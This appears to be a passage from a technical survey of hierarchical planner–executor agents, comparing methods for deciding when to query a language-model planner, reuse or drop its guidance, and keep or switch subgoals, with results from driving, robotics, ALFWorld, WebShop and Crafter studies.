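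No one else relies on a lone agent's plan for crossing the ice, so σ is 0 and the agent should keep its plan if Δ + c_R < c_P. Suppose that after a slip, returning to the planned route adds two moves and working out how to return takes as long as four, for a total of six. The agent should keep its plan if making a new one would take as long as 40 moves, but replan if it would take as long as one. As planning gets faster, there is less reason to commit to a plan, and if planning took no time, σ would be the only reason left. FrozenLake doesn't change while the planner works, so making a new plan takes computation but doesn't reduce reward, which makes the environment poorly suited to demonstrating the benefits of commitment.

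Tewari also shows why routes are fragile plans. If each of ten actions depends on the one before, a failure at a random point means rechecking 5.5 actions on average, compared with 3 if the plan is two independent chains of five. PACT's alignment step avoids much of this rechecking because the remaining moves are valid again once the agent is back on a planned square.

### Ice that changes only when the agent moves

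FrozenLake also doesn't test the main danger of committing to a plan, which is that a safe route can become unsafe after it is checked. Its holes stay in place for the whole episode, so a route that was safe when PACT checked it is still safe when the agent gets there.

The problem would appear if each ice square had a 1% chance per step of turning into a permanent hole. Suppose the agent follows a checked ten-move route on ice that isn't slippery. The first square has one step to change before the agent reaches it, the second has two, and the tenth has ten, which makes 55 chances in all. The agent arrives safely with probability 0.99⁵⁵, or about 58%. An agent that checks the map before every move, and can always find an equally short way around, faces only one chance per move, so it arrives safely with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

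PACT's alignment step would not detect such a hole, because its prompt compares the agent's actual position with the expected one. An agent following its planned route would walk into the hole.

Suitable tests of commitment to a plan have existed for decades. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold agents, which stick to their plans, with cautious ones, which reconsider often. It used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that changes while the agent is working. The benefit of commitment depended on how fast the world changed.

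## Cars and robots: reusing or dropping old guidance

PACT follows a checked route to the end, even if a hole opens on it. Most gates that decide when to query have a milder form of this weakness, because the executor keeps following the last answer until the next query, even if that answer is bad. *ASSCG* (Adaptive Slow-System Control Gate; Ang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes ignoring the last answer a separate choice for a simulated self-driving car.

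### Query, reuse or ignore

Ang and colleagues added their gate to AsyncDriver, an existing driving system. Its planner is a language model with 13 billion parameters, and its executor is a smaller network that plans the car's path at every frame, ten times per simulated second. The planner's guidance reaches the executor as a vector, a list of numbers that the executor combines with its own encoding of the road. At each frame, the gate picks one of three actions:

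- **Query** calls the planner and stores its new guidance.
- **Cache** gives the executor the stored guidance again.
- **Drop** gives the executor an empty vector, so it drives without guidance for that frame.

The system always queries the language model on the first frame. The drop option keeps the guidance stored, so the system can reuse it on a later frame without a new query.

Suppose the guidance is "move left", and a truck then comes up on the left. Reusing the guidance keeps directing the car towards the truck. A new query helps only if the planner estimates the truck's distance correctly. Otherwise, the car gets the same bad guidance again and the extra query is wasted. A gate that can only query the planner or reuse its last guidance cannot let the executor act without guidance.

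Ang and colleagues describe these situations with two kinds of interval. An *equivalent interval* is a stretch after a query in which a new query would produce nearly the same guidance vector or lead the car to steer and brake nearly the same way. A *failure interval* is a stretch in which the car drives worse with the planner's guidance than without it. In one episode on a straight road, frames 0 to 25 formed an equivalent interval and frames 25 to 40 a failure interval. AsyncDriver queried its planner at every frame and collided. With the gate, the car queried the planner only at frames 0, 22 and 89 and avoided the collision.

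The gate cannot measure either interval during driving, because that would require the queries it is meant to save. Instead, it uses a summary of the current scene, the similarity between that summary and the stored guidance, and the time since the last query. RRARA's staleness score uses similar signals, but a person chose its threshold, while ASSCG learns how to respond to them from driving results.

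The paper's title also promises less "chattering", control engineers' term for rapid switching back and forth. For example, a gate that queries when estimated difficulty exceeds 0.5 would chatter if the estimate alternated between 0.49 and 0.51. Ang and colleagues don't define the term, but they attribute "unnecessary oscillation" to gates that rely on estimates of difficulty. Their training discourages frequent queries but doesn't penalise switching between Cache and Drop, and they don't report how often the gate switches.

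### A price for every query

Reinforcement learning trains only the gate, while the planner and executor stay fixed. The gate has no fixed budget of queries. Instead, each query costs a small amount of reward:

rₜ = γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ − λ · 1(query at step t)

Here λ is 0.001, and Φ is the part of the driving score covering safety, speed limits and comfort. The last frame adds a reward for progress along the route. The first two terms are potential-based shaping, so over an episode they sum to the final potential minus the initial one. Ang and colleagues do not apply Grześ's fix of setting the final potential to zero, because that potential is part of the score they want the gate to maximise.

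On this scale, a perfect driving score is 1. Ignoring discounting, the penalty is 0.15 for querying at all 150 frames of an episode and 0.028 for 28 queries. Unlike When2Ask's penalty, this one applies even when the planner's answer changes.

Before this stage, the gate learns to copy fixed schedules. For each training scene, the researchers tried querying every 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 frames, or never, and kept the schedule with the best score. These schedules either reuse guidance between queries or never use it, so the gate has to learn from reward when to drop guidance partway through a drive.

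### Driving scores

The main test, Hard20, covers 14 types of difficult traffic scene in the nuPlan simulator, where other vehicles react to the car. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a scene scores zero if the car causes a collision with another vehicle.

| Policy | Score | Average frames between queries |
|---|---|---|
| ASSCG | 67.28 | 5.26 |
| ASSCG without Drop | 66.71 | 5.44 |
| Query at every frame | 65.00 | 1 |
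| Query at every fifth frame | 64.27 | 5 |
| One query, then reuse throughout | 63.71 | 149 |
| Random choices in ASSCG's proportions | 62.79 | – |
| Executor alone | 62.05 | – |

ASSCG made about 28 queries per episode instead of 150 and scored 2.28 points more. The fixed schedule with nearly the same number of queries scored three points less than ASSCG, so timing and selection matter here, unlike in most of Shihab and colleagues' tests. The query rate varied widely by scene, with the gate querying every 3.1 frames during lane changes but only every 29.3 frames in the high-speed scenes.

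Drop accounts for about a quarter of the gain over constant querying (0.57 points). The gate used Drop on 12% of frames and at least once in 45% of episodes. The scores are averages over three training runs, but the tables don't report the spread between runs, so the size of Drop's contribution is uncertain.

Three of the 14 scene types (changing lanes, starting straight ahead at traffic lights, and passing pick-up areas) account for over 80% of the improvement. A simpler method might achieve much of this improvement. Ang and colleagues searched for the best fixed schedule for each scene type, and these schedules scored 66.6 on average. This average is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the schedules on the test scenes, but it suggests that recognising the type of scene may matter more than deciding frame by frame.

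ASSCG cut the average computing time from 0.80 to 0.32 seconds per frame on the researchers' graphics card, but a simulated frame lasts only 0.1 seconds. When they delayed every answer by three frames, the score fell slightly, to 66.76. A query takes up to 0.82 seconds, or about eight frames in real time, so the delay in a car with this hardware could be more than twice the one they tested.

### What passes between a robot's two models

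Many robots have a similar division of labour. In the arrangement that Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe, a vision–language model with one to seven billion parameters interprets the task 7 to 10 times a second. Below it, a small network sends commands to the robot's body 120 to 200 times a second, so each message from the slow model has to serve for roughly 12 to 29 commands. Their survey compares three forms that the message can take:

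| Message | What it conveys | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The object and the action, in a form people can correct | Most detail about position, and all detail about contact and timing |
| Image of the desired scene | Where the objects and the hand should be, and what should touch what | Force and timing |
| Vector | The most information of the three | Legibility, since people cannot read it |

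The text instruction "insert the key" leaves out the angle of the key. An image can show the angle but not how hard to push. A vector could include both, but the two models have to train together so that the executor learns what the numbers mean. ASSCG's guidance is a vector, so people can't read the guidance that its gate drops. Another review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), adds that language can be ambiguous, that program code is precise but brittle, and that goal images take a lot of computation to generate.

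Xue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LeVERB*, used vectors to direct a humanoid robot's whole-body controller, which they trained by reinforcement learning. On their simulated benchmark of more than 150 tasks, the system succeeded 58.5% of the time overall and 80% on simple navigation.

### HITCH: body commands in readable form

NaVILA (2024) is an early example of a system that guides a trained walking policy with language commands. Its large model writes short spatial instructions and the policy handles real-time movement, according to *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026). The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes NaVILA as a precursor of systems that control a humanoid's whole body.

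Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HITCH*, built such a system for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The planner is Qwen3.8-27B, a vision–language model, and the executor is a *tracker*, a policy trained by reinforcement learning to follow a given motion of all the robot's joints while keeping its balance. A typical step works as follows:

1. The planner receives an image from the robot's head camera and selects points in it, for example on the edges of a box. A depth sensor supplies their positions in metres.
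2. The planner writes a command with readable fields, such as the height of the pelvis, the lean of the torso, a path for each hand, a place to walk to and a direction to look in.
3. A conventional motion-planning program turns the command into a continuous motion for the whole body.
4. The tracker follows this motion, updating its output 50 times a second.
5. When the command has finished, the planner receives a new image and a report on the robot's posture.

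HITCH also lets the planner convert positions it measured earlier to the current viewpoint and reuse them, as long as the robot hasn't walked since. After a walk, the robot knows only roughly how far it has moved, so the planner has to measure again.

Lu and colleagues trained the planner to imitate programs they had written for five basic tasks, such as carrying a box or opening a door, using 500 successful runs of each task. They then tested it on two simulated benchmarks, SIMPLE (180 episodes) and four tasks from HumanoidArena (80 episodes).

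| Planner | SIMPLE | HumanoidArena |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 3.3% | 16.3% |
| Trained on the five basic tasks | 51.1% | 42.5% |
| The same, but unable to measure positions | 2.8% | 27.5% |
| Basic tasks plus ten examples of each SIMPLE task | 98.9% | 28.8% |

Without measured positions, the planner almost never succeeded on SIMPLE, where every task includes grasping an object. Examples from SIMPLE raised success there but lowered it on HumanoidArena, because the planner became worse at tasks that don't start with picking something up from a table. The researchers left out the HumanoidArena tasks that need movements HITCH doesn't support, such as sitting, and added facts to the instructions, such as which side the shelf is on.

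On the real robot, the planner trained on the basic tasks succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts to carry a box and 6 of 10 attempts to walk to a goal around obstacles. A successful carry took about 61 seconds, including 11.5 seconds for the planner's decisions and 37 seconds for executing the commands. Because every command runs to its end before the planner gets a new image, HITCH cannot react if the box slips during a movement.

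### The same commands with a different executor

Lu and colleagues also measured how much success depends on the executor by having their hand-written programs issue the commands and changing only the tracker. The programs succeeded in 97.9% of 240 episodes with HITCH's tracker, but in 27.9% with SONIC and 12.9% with AMO, two other learned controllers.

The other two trackers had particular trouble with small steps. When commanded to step sideways, SONIC covered only 6% of the distance. The programs detected the position errors and issued corrections, but these were also side and back steps, so they failed too. HITCH's tracker had extra training on movements from the same programs, but that explains little of the gap, because the tracker reached 94.2% without that training.

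A planner that gets feedback can correct errors only with commands the executor can carry out. The posture report therefore gives the value the planner commanded and the value the robot's sensors measured for each part of the body. If the robot crouches less than commanded, the planner can detect the difference and try something else.

### ROAM: old labels on new images

*Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make guidance last longer. Its system, ROAM, controls a four-legged robot on outdoor trails. Every ten seconds, a vision–language model lists what is in view and rates the risk of each item, for example low for "gravel path" and high for "water". A faster image model then finds these items in the latest camera image about six times a second. The results go into a map used by two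 policies trained by reinforcement learning, one to choose the route and the other to place the feet.

ROAM's ratings may be ten seconds old, but the positions are recent. Water is still dangerous ten seconds later even though the robot has moved, so ROAM rarely needs to discard a rating. Signs are an exception because the robot could pass one between two queries, so when a separate detector finds a sign, the robot stops and queries the model immediately.

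This split also suits the model's strengths. Miki and colleagues tested several kinds of output on 27 photographs, using a standard search algorithm in place of the walking policies. With ROAM's ratings, 99% of the path was on safe ground. When the model wrote the path's coordinates itself, only 67% to 71% of the path was on safe ground, compared with 90% for a straight line to the goal.

On a 10.1-kilometre hike near Zermatt, the robot walked without human help 96.7% of the time. One of the two major interventions came at a fence in front of a construction site. The vision–language model had listed the fence, so its output gave no sign of a problem, but the image model failed to mark the fence correctly and the robot walked into it.

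### Executors that learn from demonstrations

Many robot arms with a language-model planner use an executor trained by imitation, usually a vision–language–action policy. Zhang and Deng explain that these policies learn motor skills mainly by copying recorded demonstrations. If designers use reinforcement learning at all, they typically add it afterwards as fine-tuning. Results from these systems therefore provide little evidence about whether a policy trained from reward will follow a planner, though they show how a weak response to instructions affects the whole system.

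*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind with two-armed robots and several simulated tasks. In one experiment, an executor that followed varied instructions was trained further on a single instruction, which made it less responsive to others. As a result, success on three two-step tasks fell from 73.3% to 32.0% with the same planner. The planner's size made little difference, as models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters all achieved success rates between 70% and 76%.

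### Reading and correcting subgoals

People can correct subgoals written in plain language. Hi Robot pairs a vision–language model, which acts as the planner, with an executor trained by imitation. It breaks a request for a sandwich into steps such as "pick up two slices" and takes feedback from the user while it works. If the user objects to cheese, the planner can leave out the step that adds it, and the executor doesn't need retraining. RT-H, a robot system from 2024, learns from human corrections.

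*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes executors that accept commands at several levels of abstraction, so the planner can vary how specific its commands are.

Readable messages also help people find out why a task failed. Gemini Robotics 1.5, from Google DeepMind, combines a planner that issues commands in language with a completion check called a *success detector*. People can use a record of the commands and the detector's results to tell whether the planner chose a bad step or the executor failed at a good one. In HITCH, Lu and colleagues used the planner's written reasoning to find the sources of errors. In some failures, the planner had selected a point on the table behind a box and then concluded that the box was several times deeper than it was. After training, however, HITCH did better on SIMPLE without written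 reasoning (98.9% against 89.4%).

A readable subgoal shows what the planner specified, but designers have to measure separately whether the executor did it, as the tests of plan-following in Crafter also showed. HITCH compares commanded and measured posture, but this covers only the body, so it doesn't show whether a hand in the right place is holding the cup.

A success detector checks whether a step worked, but it can be wrong. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues added errors to their detector's answers in simulation. Errors in 10% of checks did not reduce performance, but at higher rates, false reports of success reduced it sharply, probably because the planner moved on too early. Missed successes did less damage, since the next check could correct them. The researchers caution that a real detector's errors may persist across checks, which would leave the robot stuck on a step it has already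 finished. Their simulated detector also had exact information about which objects were touching. On a real robot with only camera images, the full system still placed 12 of 15 pieces of fruit on plates of the matching colour, compared with 9 for a simpler planner and 3 for the executor alone.

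## HiPER and STAC: learning when to keep a subgoal

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to decide on every turn whether to keep its subgoal or write a new one. HiPER has no success detector to signal when to move on.

They tested it on two text-based tasks. ALFWorld is a simulated household where the agent reads descriptions of rooms and has up to 50 turns to do a chore, such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet. WebShop is a simulated shopping site where the agent must buy a product that fits a description.

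### One model, three decisions

On each turn, the model writes three things in order: KEEP or SWITCH, the current subgoal, and one action from a list that the environment allows. If it writes KEEP, it copies the old subgoal. The probability of the whole output is a product:

π(q, g, a | s, g₋) = π(q | s, g₋) · π(g | s)^q · π(a | s, g)

Here s is the state, g₋ is the old subgoal, g is the current one and a is the action. The switch decision q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, so the middle factor disappears when the model keeps its subgoal.

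One language model is therefore both planner and executor. It runs on every turn, so keeping a subgoal saves no queries, unlike in When2Ask. Peng and colleagues wanted steadier behaviour instead, because agents without explicit subgoals tend to abandon unfinished stages, for example by heading for the cabinet before cleaning the cup.

### Credit for each decision

The main reward is 10 points at the end of a successful episode. An ordinary method has to spread the credit for it over every action that came before. HiPER divides the problem with a second network, the *critic*, which estimates two values:

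- V_high(s) is the expected return if the model chooses a new subgoal in state s.
- V_low(s, g) is the expected return if the model acts under subgoal g.

The difference between them gives the credit for the switch decision:

A_switch = (q − β) · [V_high(s) − V_low(s, g₋)]

where β is the probability of switching in that state. Suppose a new subgoal is worth 6 points on average, continuing is worth 5, and β is 0.3. Switching then earns a credit of 0.7 and keeping earns −0.3, so training makes switching more likely in this state. Sutton and colleagues' result on interrupting options compares the same two quantities, which HiPER has to estimate.

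To assign credit for a choice of subgoal, HiPER treats all the turns spent on that subgoal as one long step. If the agent spends three turns finding a cup and V_high rises from 4 to 6, the subgoal "find a cup" gets a credit of about 2, even though the reward is still many turns away. Each action gets credit for progress within its subgoal, and the last action under a subgoal is judged by the value of the state in which the next subgoal begins.

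Peng and colleagues proved that, with exact values, these credits are correct on average and the credit for actions is no noisier than in the ordinary method. In practice, the result depends on the critic. When they paired a model of 1.5 billion parameters with a critic a third of its size, success in ALFWorld fell from 95.3% to 87.5% overall and from 91.3% to 39.3% on chores with two objects.

### Where HiPER's gains come from

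The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. GiGPO, the strongest earlier method, also gives credit to individual steps but has no explicit subgoals.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

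HiPER also learned faster. The larger model passed 80% in ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 for PPO.

About half of the smaller model's lead over PPO in ALFWorld comes from the output format. When Peng and colleagues trained PPO and GiGPO with the same three-part format, PPO's success rate rose from 68.2% to 81.3% and GiGPO's from 86.7% to 91.1%. HiPER's remaining lead over GiGPO is 4.2 points, about the size of the spread between runs.

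HiPER also subtracts a penalty from the reward on every turn in which the model writes KEEP, because the model might otherwise hold one subgoal for an entire episode. This penalty matters at least as much as the credit scheme. With the best penalty, 0.3, the smaller model reached 95.3% in ALFWorld, compared with 76.6% without a penalty, which was no better than PPO with the same format. Peng and colleagues did not try the penalty with PPO, so it is unclear how much the credit scheme contributes by itself.

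They call the penalty small, but an agent that finishes in 20 turns with five switches loses 0.3 points on each of the 15 turns when it keeps its subgoal. The total of 4.5 points is almost half the reward for success. The penalty also changes which policy earns the most, since it doesn't cancel out as potential-based shaping does. An agent could avoid it entirely by rewording its subgoal on every turn.

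### Options that shrink and options that never end

Researchers faced the same problem with options long before language models. Option-Critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017, learns each option's policy and termination rule from reward. Through training, the rule comes to end an option when choosing again is worth more than continuing.

This creates a bias towards stopping. An agent that chooses well can always pick the same option again, so stopping to choose is never worth less than continuing. With no incentive to continue, the agent's options can shrink until each lasts a single step. The agent is then choosing individual actions, and the options serve no purpose.

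Harb and colleagues added a *deliberation cost* in 2018, a charge η for each switch. The agent then stops an option only if

V(s) − Q(s, o) > η

where V(s) is the value of choosing again and Q(s, o) the value of continuing with option o. If η is 0.5 and a new option would add 0.4, the agent continues. If no alternative ever adds more than 0.5, it continues until the episode ends. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, make this objection: a cost on switching alone can favour options that never end.

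HiPER's penalty has the opposite sign because it applies when the model keeps a subgoal. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues ran HiPER without that penalty on Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller and newer model than Peng and colleagues had used. By the end of training, on 55% of all turns in ALFWorld, the model replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn, rather than holding one subgoal throughout. Whether an agent keeps subgoals too long or replaces them too often seems to depend on the model and the training setup, so a designer can't know in advance which behaviour to penalize.

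### STAC: a price on both mistakes

STAC ("Stable Temporal Abstraction via Constrained Optimization") puts a price on both. It counts d, the number of turns for which the current subgoal has been active, and defines two violations:

- **Switching too early:** the model writes SWITCH when d is 1.
- **Holding on too long:** the model writes KEEP when d is 8 or more.

In the general method, training maximises the task objective while keeping the share of turns with each violation below a chosen limit. The system raises the price of a violation while its rate is above the limit and lowers it when the rate is below. In their experiments, however, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues fixed both prices at 0.1 and set no limits. The credit for a switch decision becomes

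A_STAC = A_norm − 0.1 · (c_early + c_late)

where A_norm is HiPER's credit, rescaled so that its standard deviation is 1, and each c is 1 if that violation occurred and 0 otherwise. The price is thus a tenth of a standard deviation. It can tip a close decision, but a decision with a clear advantage still goes through.

STAC leaves the reward, the critic and the credit for subgoals and actions unchanged, so the penalty for switching subgoals on one turn does not spread to other turns. The best policy may still change, because the model loses 0.1 for moving on from a subgoal even when that subgoal is complete after one turn.

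The success rates below are percentages, averaged over the best checkpoint from each of three runs. Both versions ran without HiPER's penalty on KEEP.

| Task and model | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-0.6B | 83.3 | 91.4 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-0.6B | 61.4 | 69.3 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-1B | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 17.6 |

The estimates are rough because there were so few runs. The first gain, 8.1 points, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 16. The comparison also doesn't show that STAC beats HiPER at its best, because the KEEP penalty made a large difference in Peng and colleagues' tests. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned penalty, or a simple ban on switching after one turn, might achieve the same gains.

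They also tested each price separately in ALFWorld with Qwen3-0.6B. The violation rates are shares of all turns near the end of training.

| Version | Success | Switched too early | Held on too long | Average turns per subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | 83.3% | 55.3% | 14.7% | 1.7 |
| Price on early switching only | 89.2% | 8.5% | 18.5% | 4.7 |
| Price on holding on only | 84.1% | 56.5% | 4.5% | 1.6 |
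| Both prices | 91.4% | 7.3% | 9.8% | 4.0 |

HiPER made both mistakes, replacing most subgoals immediately and keeping a few too long. Penalizing early switching recovered most of the gain in success. It also slightly increased how often subgoals were kept too long, as the objection to the deliberation cost predicts, but this increase could be due to chance. The difference in success between using one penalty and using two is too small to be conclusive with three runs.

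Raising both penalties to 0.4 reduced early switching to 2.2% of turns and holding on too long to 5.4%, but success also fell to 87.5%, probably because the penalties prevented some switches that the task needed. STAC's counter records how long a subgoal has lasted, not whether the agent has completed it. HIPIF, another recent system, has the model judge completion at each step and compress the record of each finished subgoal into a short summary.

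The biggest improvement came on chores that involve two objects, where the agent has to finish with one object before turning to the other. Success on these chores rose from 23.1% to 81.1%, though results varied enormously between HiPER's runs. The overall success rate is also a poor measure of how well an agent uses subgoals. By the end of training, only 1.6% of one run's outputs had a valid format, so its switch decisions were mostly unreadable, yet it still completed 81.2% of chores.

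### Why one interval does not suit every task

Renewing the plan at a fixed interval is simpler than learning when to switch. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three intervals in *PilotRL*, which uses one language model as both planner and executor. The model normally revises the remaining steps of its plan after every action. For the test, they made the finished system, based on a model with 8 billion parameters, renew its plan less often in BabyAI.

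| Plan renewed | Score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.24 | 15.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.57 | 18.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 53.28 | 24.5 |

The score falls by 15 points, or 22%, between the first row and the last. Lu and colleagues label it a success rate, but 68.24 is also the system's overall BabyAI score, which averages task completion and efficiency as judged by another language model. Some of the drop may therefore reflect longer routes rather than failures. The model had also trained only with a new plan at every step, so the test doesn't show how well it would do after training with older plans.

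Renewing the plan every 5 steps takes about 5 plans per episode, compared with 16 when the plan is renewed at every step. If writing a plan takes as long as L actions, the average episode lasts 15.8 + 15.8L action-lengths with a new plan at every step and 24.5 + 4.9L with one every 5 steps. Episodes therefore take less time with the longer interval if writing a plan takes more than about 0.8 of an action, but the agent still scores lower.

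In Crafter, by contrast, Paglieri and colleagues got their best fixed-interval results from planning less often. Their scores are shares of the maximum reward:

| Model and training | Never plans | Plans every 4 steps | Plans every step | Decides when to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, no extra training | 0.343 | 0.379 | 0.349 | – |
| 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | – | – | 0.210 |
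| 8 billion, examples first, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | – | – | 0.387 |

For the large model, planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every fourth step and scored about the same as never planning. The table has no small model trained to plan at a fixed interval, so it doesn't show whether learned timing beats a well-chosen interval with the same training.

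PilotRL's planner revises its existing plan and keeps the steps it has completed, while Paglieri and colleagues' agent writes a new plan. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Paglieri and colleagues also point out that how long a plan stays useful depends on its accuracy, its level of detail and how fast the world changes.

The best interval also depends on the model. In the graph-search task, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it planned once at the start or not at all, probably because the task was easy for it. In Crafter, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model did worse the more often it planned, unlike the 70-billion-parameter model.

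Even within one benchmark, subgoals differ in length. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues counted the subgoals in solved ALFWorld episodes to choose their eight-turn threshold. Examining an object under a lamp took 3.5 subgoals on average, and moving two objects took 8.4. If an agent spread its 50 turns evenly, each subgoal would last about 14 turns in the first chore and 6 in the second. The result also depends on the turn limit, which isn't a property of the chore. With the 15-turn limit that Peng and colleagues used in WebShop, the same formula would give a threshold of about 3.

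A fixed planning interval works poorly when subgoals differ in length. Suppose a task has a subgoal that takes 3 steps, followed by one that takes 12, and the planner sends a plan every 5 steps. The agent finishes the first subgoal at step 3 and wastes two steps waiting for the next plan. The planner then interrupts the second subgoal at least twice, when no new subgoal is needed. A shorter interval reduces the waste but adds interruptions, and a longer one does the reverse.

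Paglieri and colleagues' trained agent kept some plans much longer than others, with a median of 14 steps between plans and an average of 23. According to a language model used as a judge, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. But when the researchers loosened the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model, the agent learned to plan only once, at the start of each episode.

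### Training the planner and the executor together

HiPER and PilotRL use a large language model for every action. HERAKLES, which Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested in Crafter, keeps the language-model planner separate from a small, fast executor and trains both at once.

Training the planner and executor together is difficult because each has to learn while the other is changing. If the planner sets iron as a subgoal early in training, the executor nearly always fails, and the planner learns to avoid that subgoal. The executor then gets no practice with iron, even if it could have learned to get it. Neither can improve unless the other changes. The planner can also rely on an outdated estimate of the executor's skill.

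HERAKLES deals with this by making the planner's choices depend on what the executor can already do:

1. The system receives a goal. A separate network, the competence estimator, predicts which goals the executor can reliably achieve from here.
2. The planner chooses a subgoal from that list, and the executor pursues it until it succeeds or runs out of steps. The planner then chooses again, up to a maximum number of subgoals.
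3. The planner learns from the sequence of subgoals it chose. The executor learns from each subgoal separately.
4. The executor also learns from the entire sequence of actions, labelled with the original goal. Carta and colleagues call this *skill compilation*.

For example, the planner might get a stone pickaxe by choosing "collect wood", "make wood pickaxe" and "collect stone" before the final crafting step. With enough such sequences, the executor learns to make one from the single instruction "make stone pickaxe". That instruction then joins the planner's list, and the planner can use it as one step towards iron.

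The list resembles SayCan's feasibility scores, except that SayCan had a fixed set of skills and this list grows. Restricting the planner to mastered goals also makes the executor's behavior more stable, since a skill that works 95% of the time has little room to change. The executor still practices harder goals, because the system sets goals as overall tasks as well as subgoals. This breaks the deadlock in the iron example if some combination of mastered skills leads to iron.

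HERAKLES applies its own form of deliberation cost, multiplying the planner's reward by an extra factor of γ^c for each subgoal after the first, where c is the cost of a decision. With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, the factor is about 0.90. A goal reached with four subgoals then earns about 0.74 of what it would earn with one, before the ordinary discount for time. The deliberation cost therefore favors a single long skill once the executor has learned it. It is less likely to cause endless subgoals here because every subgoal has a step limit.

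Carta and colleagues describe the two learners as a leader and a follower. Mathematicians have proved that training in such problems can converge if one side learns much more slowly than the other. This result motivated the design, but the proofs cover simpler settings than a language model and a neural network in Crafter. Carta and colleagues conclude that the combination makes learning more efficient and helps the agent adapt to new goals. The method assumes that hard goals break down into easier ones on the same list, and that another system has already supplied the goals and a reward for each.

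Other systems hold either the planner or the executor fixed while the other learns, so that neither has to adapt to changes in the other. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues describe two such systems in their overview of the field. HiMAC alternates between improving the planner with the executor fixed and improving the executor with the plan fixed. Multi² trains its planner on example subgoals, then freezes it while the executor learns from reward.

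PilotRL trains a model in three stages. The model first learns to follow plans written by a stronger model, then to write good plans, and finally to do both with the task as its only goal. At the start of the last stage, its plans' quality score fell before rising. Lu and colleagues suspect that the planner was adjusting to what the executor could do. Rewarding all three abilities from the beginning lowered the average score over six benchmarks from 69.6 to 67.3.

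They also compared one model in both roles, which averaged 69.6, with two separate models, which averaged 65.7. But the separate models had skipped the final stage, where the two roles are practised together. A single model that also skipped it averaged 67.8, so almost half of the 3.9-point gap comes from practising the roles together and the rest from sharing one network.
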